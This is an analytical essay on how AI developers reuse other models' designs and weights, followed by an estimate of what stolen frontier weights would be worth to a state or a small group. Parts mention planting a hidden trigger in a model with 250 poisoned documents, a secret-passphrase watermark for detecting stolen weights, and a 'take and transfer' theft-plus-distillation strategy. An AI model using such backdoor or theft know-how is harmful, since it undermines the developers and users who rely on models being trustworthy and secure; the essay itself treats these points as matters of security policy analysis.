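Alibaba and DeepSeek copied LLaMA's design but did not try to reproduce the model. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes adopting LLaMA's approach with some modifications. DeepSeek's first language-model report, from January 2024, describes an architecture whose details largely follow LLaMA's. Both companies then trained from random weights on their own text.

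For Qwen, it is possible to estimate roughly what LLaMA's weights could have saved. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Alibaba trained its 14B model on 3 trillion tokens, and Meta trained LLaMA 13B on 1 trillion:

14 × 3.0 ÷ (13 × 1.0) ≈ 3.2

Training Qwen-14B took about 3.2 times as much computing as training LLaMA 13B, so starting from Meta's weights would have saved Alibaba less than a third of the computing, even if all of Meta's training had been useful to it. Much of that training would not have been useful, because LLaMA's token vocabulary covered Chinese poorly and Alibaba replaced it.

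Borrowing of this kind is now routine. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined the Transformers library, a collection of reference code for running open models. Of 48 language-model architectures added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model. Llama was the most common source, with 80 blocks reused in 47 architectures, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 13. Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional setting that is normally off.

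The counts overstate how much design was borrowed. Around 2024 the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of older ones, so the figures may count a developer as a borrower even if it reached a similar design independently. Meta also didn't invent most of what the others reused. EleutherAI traces the main components of Llama 2 to earlier papers, including a 2020 Google paper and a method for tracking word order that the Chinese company Zhuiyi published in 2021. Meta had combined these components into a design that worked, and competitors could copy it from Meta's paper.

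### The accusation against Yi

The Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023, five months after its founding. A developer who posts as ehartford noticed that the model used Llama's exact architecture, with only two weight tensors renamed. He asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that existing software would work with the model. Richard Lin of 01.AI agreed and said the team had renamed parts during its experiments and forgotten to change them back.

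Others took the new names as a sign of concealment. 01.AI told Chinese media that Yi drew on leading public results and that its design was based on GPT's proven structure (TechNode, 2023). In February 2024 The New York Times wrote that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that the company had built on it by training with new data. Readers could easily take this to mean that Yi was a derivative of Llama.

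The evidence did not support the claim that Yi was built from Llama's weights. Comparing names and layouts can show that two models have the same architecture, but not that one started from the other's weights. Yi's layers are 7,168 numbers wide and LLaMA 33B's are 6,656, so Meta's weight matrices would not have fitted without being enlarged. Yi also had its own vocabulary, twice the size of Llama's. In *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, JosephusCheung asked about the model's status and was told that Yi used the Llama architecture but was not a derivative of Llama.

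Ehartford himself called sharing an architecture normal and pointed out that such models can have completely different training data, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. EleutherAI made the same argument at length. 01.AI had to build its own collection of English and Chinese text and its own training system, because Meta had released neither for Llama 2. Sharing Llama's architecture did save 01.AI's users some work, since they could run Yi with tools made for Llama.

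### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, borrowed from two Chinese models when it built its first large model. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, and published the weights on 15 July 2026.

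The debt to DeepSeek is limited to the mixture-of-experts part of the model, which, by the company's account, "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Each such layer has 256 experts to choose from, as in V3, and two more that process every token. A router scores the 256 and picks six. The difficulty is that a router tends to favour a few experts early in training, and the others then learn little. DeepSeek's solution, which Inkling also uses, adds an adjustable number to each score:

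chosen experts = the six with the highest (score + bias)

The training software raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. In V3, the bias affects only which experts the router picks. The scores alone determine how much each expert's output counts, so balancing the load does little harm to the answers.

The rest of Inkling is less like V3. Raschka counts 55 layers in which each token can draw only on the nearest 512 tokens and 11 in which it can draw on the whole text. Inkling also uses a less common way of tracking word order, and every layer has four small filters that mix information from neighbouring tokens. Raschka notes that the company published no test of what these filters contribute. Such tests are usually missing from technical reports. Türkoğlu found a controlled test for only 19 of the 73 new features claimed in a sample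 of 40 reports, so a developer who copies a published design often can't tell which parts matter.

Thinking Machines also relied on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned Inkling on examples written by open-weight models, including K2.5. Reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and these examples got Inkling to that point. The company then sampled more than 30 million attempts in its own reinforcement learning, which took most of the post-training compute. Because it used only K2.5's outputs, paid access to the model would have worked as well as having the weights.

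*Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026) attributes much of the project's speed to the borrowed expert design and first examples. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* dates the company's first data collection to 2025, so the whole project took at most nineteen months. The borrowing surely made some experiments unnecessary, but it could not have replaced the pretraining run. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same rule of thumb Inkling's run needed about 3.4 times as much computing as V3's.

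Thinking Machines at first gained little on text by pretraining its own model, Inkling. Inkling scored 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing, and K2.5 scored 76.8%. On graduate-level science, K2.5 was slightly ahead, at 87.9% to 87.2%. Inkling was clearly ahead of K2.5 in command-line work, but K2.6 and GLM 5.2, both free to download, beat it. The company could have had a text model of about the same quality by retraining K2.5, as Cursor did.

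But Thinking Machines also wanted a model that understood speech, which it planned to use in a system for live conversation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company focused on making the model easy to customise and did not try to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. It sells a fine-tuning service, so its own base model is also part of the product.

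The larger benefit appeared in the next models. Along with Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab previewed Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights and matched or beat the larger model on many tests. The company attributes this to better pretraining data and an improved recipe. In November 2026 it announced a successor in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, again crediting improvements at every stage, including more efficient pretraining. A company that had only retrained K2.5 would have learned much less about pretraining. These gains are an example of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage.

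### Nvidia's smaller Llamas

Nvidia did reuse weights, although it could certainly pretrain. In June 2024 it published a model of its own with 340 billion weights. Two months later its researchers described shrinking Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size. Their method combined pruning, which removes parts of a network, with a form of distillation in which the small model learns from the large one's probabilities and not just from its written answers:

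1. Train the original model a little further on Nvidia's own text, because Meta had not published Llama's.
2. Run about a thousand text samples through it and record how strongly each part of each layer responds.
3. Remove the parts that respond least. In the better of two versions, this cut the internal width from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 and kept all 32 layers.
4. Give both models the same text. For every token, each model produces a probability for every possible next token.
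5. Adjust the small model's weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and repeat steps 4 and 5 with new text.

The usual measure of that difference is

difference = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

where *p* is the large model's probability for a token and *q* is the small model's. Suppose a text continues "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Ordinary pretraining rewards the small model only for predicting "Canberra". With distillation, it also learns how likely the large model thought "Sydney" or "a" would be, so it gets more information from each token. Paid services usually reveal few of these probabilities or none, which makes this a case where having the weights is much better than buying answers.

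Nvidia needed 94 billion tokens to make its 4-billion-weight model from Llama's weights. Meta had used about 15 trillion, or 160 times as many, to train the 8B original. Nvidia's model scored 60.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for the original. Nvidia could have pretrained a model of that size itself, but starting from Llama's weights produced a good one with far less training.

In 2025 Nvidia applied related methods to much larger models. It cut Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion weights so that the model would run on a single machine with eight H100s. It also cut Llama 3.3 70B to 49 billion weights, to fit on one H100. It then trained both models to reason. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it gains when more companies can afford to use them, whoever did the pretraining. It also kept pretraining its own models.

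### SOLAR

The South Korean company Upstage went in the opposite direction in December 2023 and made a small model larger. Its researchers called the method depth up-scaling:

1. Load the weights of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, and make a second copy.
2. Remove the last eight layers from the first copy and the first eight from the second.
3. Stack the remaining 24 layers of the second copy on the 24 of the first.
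4. Continue pretraining the resulting 48-layer model.

Stacking two complete copies would have fed the output of layer 32 into a copy of layer 1, which was trained to take raw text as input. Removing eight layers on each side of the join reduced the mismatch. The stacked model was still worse than Mistral 7B at first, but it recovered quickly with further training. The finished base model, SOLAR 10.7B, averaged 66.0 on six common tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. Some of that gain came from the added training rather than the extra layers, but the two averages don't show how much.

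Upstage disclosed that the weights came from Mistral, whose licence allowed their reuse. Reusing them let a small company replace a full pretraining run with a shorter one. It did not keep Upstage from learning to pretrain, since two years later the company trained a model with about 100 billion weights from scratch.

### Pangu and Qwen

Nvidia and Upstage named the models whose weights they reused. When a developer denies reusing weights, outsiders have to look for evidence in the model's files. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

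HonestAGI examined the tables of weights used for attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. For each table in every layer, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of their spread. It then compared how this spread changed from layer to layer in the two models and reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group argued that further training changes individual weights but leaves this pattern mostly intact, so it works as a fingerprint.

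Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had developed Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips with an original architecture. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on other open-source models, and said it had followed their licences. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on the Pangu team then published a letter alleging that colleagues had relabelled competitors' models, but gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

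The test is suggestive but weak. It reduces billions of weights to a few curves with one point for each layer, and two models with similar designs and training settings might produce similar curves even if neither was copied from the other. A score of 0.927 can't be interpreted without knowing how often unrelated models score that high, and critics on GitHub gave examples of other pairs of models with high scores. Early checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved near the start of training, would be much better evidence, because they would be almost random if the model was trained from scratch but not if it started from Qwen.

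### South Korea's contest

In 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to build national AI models and required them to train the models from scratch. The first evaluation, in January 2026, became a public test of what counted as training from scratch.

At the start of the month Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the company Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model by Z.ai. He had compared the two models' normalisation weights, which keep the numbers passing between layers in a stable range. He found a cosine similarity of 0.989:

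cosine similarity = sum of *aᵢbᵢ* ÷ (√sum of *aᵢ*² × √sum of *bᵢ*²)

Cosine similarity is a poor measure for such weights, because they are mostly positive and close to one another in size. Two unrelated lists whose numbers average 1 and typically differ from that average by 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first brings the score for unrelated lists close to zero. Upstage made this point within days at a public session, where it also showed its training logs and checkpoints. Ko apologised.

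The case against Naver Cloud was stronger. Its model's vision encoder, the component that processes images, had weights almost identical to those in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder. It said it chose the encoder because it was proven and widely compatible, not because it couldn't make one, and that it had trained the language model itself. The government still ruled that Naver did not meet the independence requirement and eliminated it. A third team, SK Telecom, faced questions about code that resembled DeepSeek's, but it had trained its own weights and advanced to the next round.

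The government therefore allowed teams to borrow a design but treated borrowed weights as disqualifying, even in a single component. The rule gave teams a strong reason not to reuse weights, regardless of how useful they were. Naver evidently found Alibaba's encoder useful enough to risk disqualification.

### Why capable developers reused weights or left them alone

| Model | What its developer took | Tokens in the developer's own training | Likely reason |
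|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Architecture and recipe of LLaMA | 1 trillion | A licence for commercial use |
| Qwen-14B | Architecture and approach of LLaMA | 3 trillion | Longer training and better Chinese |
| Inkling | Expert design of DeepSeek-V3; outputs of Kimi K2.5 and others | 45 trillion, before post-training | Speech and images; a base for its fine-tuning service |
| Nvidia's 4B Llama | Weights of Llama 3.1 8B | 94 billion | A small model at low cost |
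| SOLAR 10.7B | Weights of Mistral 7B | Not in the comparison above | A larger model without a full pretraining run |
| Naver's model | Weights of Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder | Not public in comparable form | A ready-made component |

RAND's distinction between weights and insights predicted that developers able to pretrain their own models would adopt published methods and mostly not use the available weights. This is roughly what happened with general-purpose base models. Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek's models and Inkling were all trained from random weights. Their developers wanted more training, another language or other kinds of input, which the available weights would have only partly provided.

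The prediction fails for narrower jobs, where these developers still use other companies' weights. Nvidia used them to get a small model with less than 1% of the tokens, and Naver used them to get a working vision encoder. Time can matter as much as cost, so Mistral AI retrained Llama 2 to have a model for its first customers sooner. DeepSeek trained its competitors' Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1, then published the resulting weights. Being able to pretrain makes other companies' weights less valuable to a developer but not worthless, because it still has limited GPUs and staff for each model.

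The public record probably understates how valuable weights were, because reuse is hard to prove and developers can easily deny it. A shared architecture is almost no evidence of reuse, as in Yi's case, and simple similarity scores misled Sionic AI. The clearest discoveries came from carelessness, such as the Kimi identifier in Cursor's traffic, or from parts left nearly unchanged, such as Naver's encoder. A developer that enlarged a model, reordered its parts and trained it on another trillion tokens might leave much fainter traces. Technical reports rarely help. Türkoğlu found that only one in 40 disclosed the data mixture, the number of tokens and the compute together. The public cases are therefore a minimum, and they are least likely to include the companies with the most to lose from admitting reuse.

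The other distortion comes from the papers that developers released alongside their weights, which make the weights look cheaper to replace than they would be without published instructions. Geng and Liu could match LLaMA without its file because Meta had disclosed its training settings and the sources of its text. With the file alone, they would have had to work out most of these themselves. Nvidia's pruning needed far fewer instructions. Its researchers had neither Meta's training text nor its training system, but they still produced a useful small model using 94 billion tokens of their own.

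## How far the evidence applies to stolen frontier weights

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's closed weights, so estimates of what such weights would be worth to a thief rely on cases that only partly resemble such a theft. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers when it leaked, and developers released the later models deliberately. Some of these differences make the estimates too high, and others make them too low.

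### How a theft differs from a release

LLaMA was well behind the best models of its day. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and it scored about 86% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. Anyone willing to pay could soon use a much better model than the leaked one. A thief with a frontier model would have no better model to buy for a while, so stolen frontier weights would be worth more in this respect than the LLaMA leak suggests. Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier, but Moonshot AI was selling access to it before releasing the weights.

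By contrast, LLaMA's ease of use overstates what a bare weight file is worth, because Meta published a paper and working code, while a thief might get only tables of numbers. Participants in a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, considered this case. A thief could not tell from the layout of the tables which activation function the model used (the simple formula a layer applies to its numbers between multiplications), but could try the standard ones and keep whichever scored best. New design features would be much harder to work out. One participant guessed that the work could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, a range too wide to be of much use. The more helpful point was that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal some of the code too. RAND likewise considers a model's architecture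 harder to protect than its weights. If the thief also takes the code, LLaMA perhaps overstates the value of the stolen weights only slightly.

LLaMA's users could also build on each other's work. Presser's settings, Gerganov's program and Wang's training script were available to everyone within days. A thief who wants to keep the theft secret has to solve problems alone, though with free software that didn't exist in March 2023. But the thief has a model that competitors lack, whereas LLaMA gave no downloader an advantage over any other. Someone relying on the public record would therefore overestimate how much a small, isolated group could do with a set of weights, and underestimate the competitive value of being the only outsider to have them.

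The legal right to use weights matters mainly to businesses. Cursor and Harvey could openly sell products built on Moonshot AI's weights, but a company could not safely do that with stolen ones. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer could detect stolen weights by training a model to respond in a recognisable way to a secret passphrase, then trying the passphrase on any suspicious service. The record of companies that post-train open weights therefore overstates what stolen weights would be worth to an ordinary firm. Criminals and intelligence services have less to fear. *Runaway LLaMA* made a similar point in March 2023, calling it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers, such as Alpaca's makers, followed the rules.

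When LLaMA leaked, free models of similar size were poor, so the weights added a lot for hobbyists. A thief in late 2026 could download K3.1 Pro, which trails the best closed models by a few months, so LLaMA's history overstates the value of a theft today. Later open-weight releases understate that value, because they had such close free substitutes that hardly anyone needed a particular one, while a stolen frontier model would be ahead of every free model.

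### NovelAI, Miqu and Llama 3.1 405B

Three other leaks are in some ways closer to theft. In October 2022 an intruder copied source code and the weights of an image model from NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for stories and anime-style pictures. NovelAI had started selling access to the model only days before, and had made it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public.

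Hobbyists had the leaked model running in free software within days. Over the following months they fine-tuned it further and merged it with other models. Merging blends two models of the same design, most simply by averaging each pair of weights:

new weight = 0.5 × weight in model A + 0.5 × weight in model B

Merging makes a model's origin harder to trace, and people who had never downloaded the leaked file could use the merged model. Hobbyists say that most anime-style models for Stable Diffusion 1.5 eventually descended from NovelAI's. The company lost exclusive use of its new product almost immediately. It stayed in business and released newer models, but there is no public estimate of how many subscribers it lost to the free copies.

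The next leak was of a language model with 70 billion weights. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face in late January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. In most early community tests, the model did at least as well as Mixtral, Mistral AI's best open model at the time. In some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company kept closed.

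Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify its source. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

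Hobbyists fine-tuned Miqu too. *Senku 70B Full exl2 3.5bpw* derives from a copy of Miqu that someone had converted back to a higher-precision format, which makes training easier but can't restore the detail lost in quantization. Senku scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Its developer put their own changes in the public domain, but the model still contained Mistral's weights. One compressed version has since fallen to two downloads a month. The leak did Mistral no visible harm, and the company apparently didn't try to have the files removed.

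The base models behind NovelAI's model and Miqu were already free, so those leaks gave outsiders only each company's further training. The LLaMA leak gave them the pretraining. A stolen frontier model would include both, so none of these leaks is a good guide to its full value.

Llama 3.1 405B was much nearer the frontier. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) judged it competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks. According to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, someone allegedly posted the model on Hugging Face and 4chan on 22 July 2024. Meta released it the next day. Anyone who had downloaded the leaked copy had it only one day early, too little time to build anything notable. The leak did Meta no visible harm, since the company was about to give the model away.

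Llama 3.1 405B's later history shows how quickly even frontier weights fall behind. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model second of the 67 it tracked at release, and later 169th of 248. Someone who had stolen the weights and kept them secret would now have a worse model than many that are free.

### Reported leaks in 2025 and 2026

Most later incidents exposed something other than weights. Days before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, developers spotted repositories with the models' names and a configuration file, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. In March 2026, a badly configured website system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some describing an unreleased model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* reports that Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed.

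The following month, outsiders gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that the company offered only to selected organisations. According to AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training supplier. The group had reportedly been using Mythos ever since, though not for cyberattacks. Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, they had access to the service and not the weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

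One upload is presented as stolen frontier weights. In *numbat*, an anonymous user, burner22, describes it as a half-trained copy of Anthropic's next large model, with about 14 trillion weights in 772 files. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up about 7 terabytes, close to the 7.72 claimed, but a forger could also have calculated a plausible size. The upload includes only the first of the 772 files, so nobody can run the model to see how good it is, and the claim is unproven.

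All these cases became public because someone posted files or talked to reporters. A state that stole weights for its own use would do neither, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

### Why a thief might gain little

Banerjee gives three reasons to doubt that stolen weights are worth much, in a short post that he describes as hastily written.

- **Serving customers:** a state such as Russia has too few GPUs to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model were better than anything on the market, its owner could release it and serve it more cheaply than the thief.
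- **Research insights:** the file reveals the architecture but little else about how the developer made the model.
- **Resale:** another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but it has little reason to if free models are only a couple of months behind.

The argument about serving customers is convincing for Russia but less so for China. Just Security, citing a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, puts China's share of the world's high-end AI computing at 14%, compared with 74% for the United States. China's smaller share is still enough to serve a great many customers. Banerjee also allows an exception to the argument about insights. If a company had trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to get trade secrets out of the model by asking it questions.

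Lohn told a US congressional commission in April that, until recently, China had limited reasons to steal AI (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants its technology to reach as many users as possible. Cheap models that are good enough for most work serve that purpose without theft.

China's government may also distrust American models. Lohn mentions research in which 250 documents in the training text were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. A thief can't easily rule out such a trigger by reading the weights, so connecting a stolen model to military systems would be a considerable risk.

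A developer can also copy a good deal of a model's ability without stealing its weights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gets around American companies' protections on their weights. Chinese developers also need less computing power this way, because American machines generate the training examples. Weights still have some advantages over answers bought through an account. Nvidia's pruning, for example, used Llama's full probabilities for every token. But if a thief could have bought 90% of the benefit through ordinary accounts, the theft adds only the other 10%.

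### Unreleased models

Distillation through paid access works only if the owner sells access. Lohn made this point about Mythos, saying that because outsiders could not try the model, China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. He added that AI companies are even more attractive targets because they hold lists of thousands of newly found, unfixed software flaws. Those lists would be valuable even to an attacker who never ran the model, so part of the gain from such a break-in might not come from the weights.

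The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls the theft of unreleased models the real danger to American interests. In the "take and transfer" strategy it describes, Chinese developers would steal a large model and then use distillation to pass its abilities to small, cheap ones. That would ease the shortage of chips for running the large model. The strategy is technically plausible, since DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into six smaller models. But the smallest of these learned to solve competition problems without gaining R1's wider knowledge of science, which suggests a limit to what distillation can transfer.

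Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines that OpenAI has a model, GPT-8, that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier to leap ahead. If the country kept that advantage for five months, it would do research that would otherwise have taken it 25 months, a gain of 20 months.

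That is probably an upper limit. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need GPUs. A model that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast on OpenAI's machines may achieve much less in a laboratory with a fraction of the computing power. OpenAI would also still have the model, its training recipe and the staff who built it. The theft alone would therefore help the thief catch up, but overtaking OpenAI would require something more, such as better use of the model or a slowdown at OpenAI.

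The advantage may also be brief. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. In this one ability, someone who stole Mythos in April 2026 would therefore have led everyone except Anthropic and its chosen customers for less than half a year. Five months is still a long time for an intelligence agency that already has a list of targets.

### The RAND and NTIA assessments

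In a 2024 report based on interviews with 32 experts and other sources, RAND argues for protecting weights by comparing the cost of making a model with the cost of running it. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than $0.005 to generate a thousand tokens. For $78 million, a thief with the weights could therefore generate at least 15.6 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison covers what a thief saves by not training the same model but leaves out what the thief gains over using a free one.

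RAND accounts for this in its list of things to consider when choosing a level of security, which includes whether similar capabilities are "already available through other means". RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing LLaMA and Miqu. That description is generous, since both were well behind GPT-4 within two weeks of leaking, if not before. The later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leaves out any measure of the impact of particular thefts.

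The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, addressed a related question in July 2024, when it considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of its report, counts a risk or benefit as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are closed.
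2. It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
3. It goes beyond what existing open-weight models already make possible.

NTIA wrote this test for releases, but it also applies to thefts. Mythos in April 2026 would have met all three conditions for an attacker without access to it. The leaked Llama 3.1 405B met the third for one day, until Meta released the same file to everyone. A frontier model stolen today would meet the third only for tasks that the best open model can't already do.

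The agency also explained the limits of evidence like that in the earlier sections. Most research covers models that are already public, so it provides a baseline but is relatively little help in predicting what a future model would add. Clear evidence of danger might appear only after a release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them for the time being. It proposed treating the abilities of the best closed models as one warning sign, because open models would probably match them within months or years.

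Estimates of that delay varied even then. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites one group's estimate of about a year and a half and a company's estimate of six months to a year. Meta said no general estimate was possible. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4's MMLU score that month, sixteen months after GPT-4 came out.

The delay is now shorter, but it could grow again. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep allowing the free release of basic models, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones within the country. They also report that leading Chinese AI founders believe a shortage of computing power puts the country about two years behind the United States. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers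 have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, but open releases have continued. A two-year gap is therefore plausible, but not the most likely outcome.

### The same theft by a state and by a small group

An invented example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose a state and a small criminal group each steal the same frontier model. The state has the hardware to run 1,000 copies at once, and the group can run one. For each month that the stolen model is ahead of the best free one, a copy earns $1,000 more per month than a copy of the free model would. Both models cost the same to run, so hardware costs cancel out.

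If the best free model is three months behind at the time of the theft, and free models improve steadily, the thief's lead shrinks from three months to zero over the next three months. It averages 2.5 months in the first month, 1.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third. One copy therefore earns an extra $2,500, then $1,500, then $500, or $4,500 in all. In general:

marginal value = copies × monthly gain per month of lead × (lead at the start)² ÷ 2

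The lead is squared because a longer lead makes the stolen model both more useful at the start and useful for longer.

| Thief | Best free model 3 months behind | Best free model 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Small group, 1 copy | $4,500 | $288,000 |
| State, 1,000 copies | $4.5 million | $288 million |

The delay is eight times as long in the last column, but the weights are worth 64 times as much. This may explain some of the disagreement among experts. Banerjee's doubts about resale assume a gap of a couple of months. Even the state's gain might not justify the expense and diplomatic risk of a theft when the gap is that short, but it almost certainly would if the gap were two years.

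A delay also removes a larger share of the value when the lead is short. If either thief needs a month to get the model running, a three-month lead shrinks to two months, and the value per copy falls from $4,500 to $2,000. With a two-year lead, the same delay reduces the value by only about 8%. Stealing a model three months before its release can extend a three-month lead to six months, which makes the weights worth four times as much to a thief who can't use the paid service after the release.

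The state may have a better alternative to the stolen model than the public does. Suppose its own developers have a secret model three months behind the stolen one, while the best free model is two years behind. The theft is then worth $4.5 million to the state and still worth $288,000 to the small group. The state's gain falls from 1,000 times the group's to about 16 times.

Faster AI research could raise the state's gain well above the figures in the table. Suppose the stolen model makes its research five times as fast, a free model three months behind makes it four times as fast, and one two years behind makes it 1.2 times as fast. In the first three months, the state would do 15 months' worth of research with the stolen model, 12 with the newer free model and 3.6 with the older one. The theft would therefore gain it 3 months of research if the newer free model were available, and 11.4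 if only the older one were. The small group would gain nothing from faster research, because it can't train a successor.

The calculation is least reliable for a thief with a single important task. If the stolen model can break into a bank's network and no free model can, the thief needs one copy for a few days, and 999 more would add little. Renting eight cards suitable for a model the size of Kimi K3 costs $36 an hour, or about $2,600 for three days. The bank could lose thousands of times that amount, but the table counts only the thief's gains.
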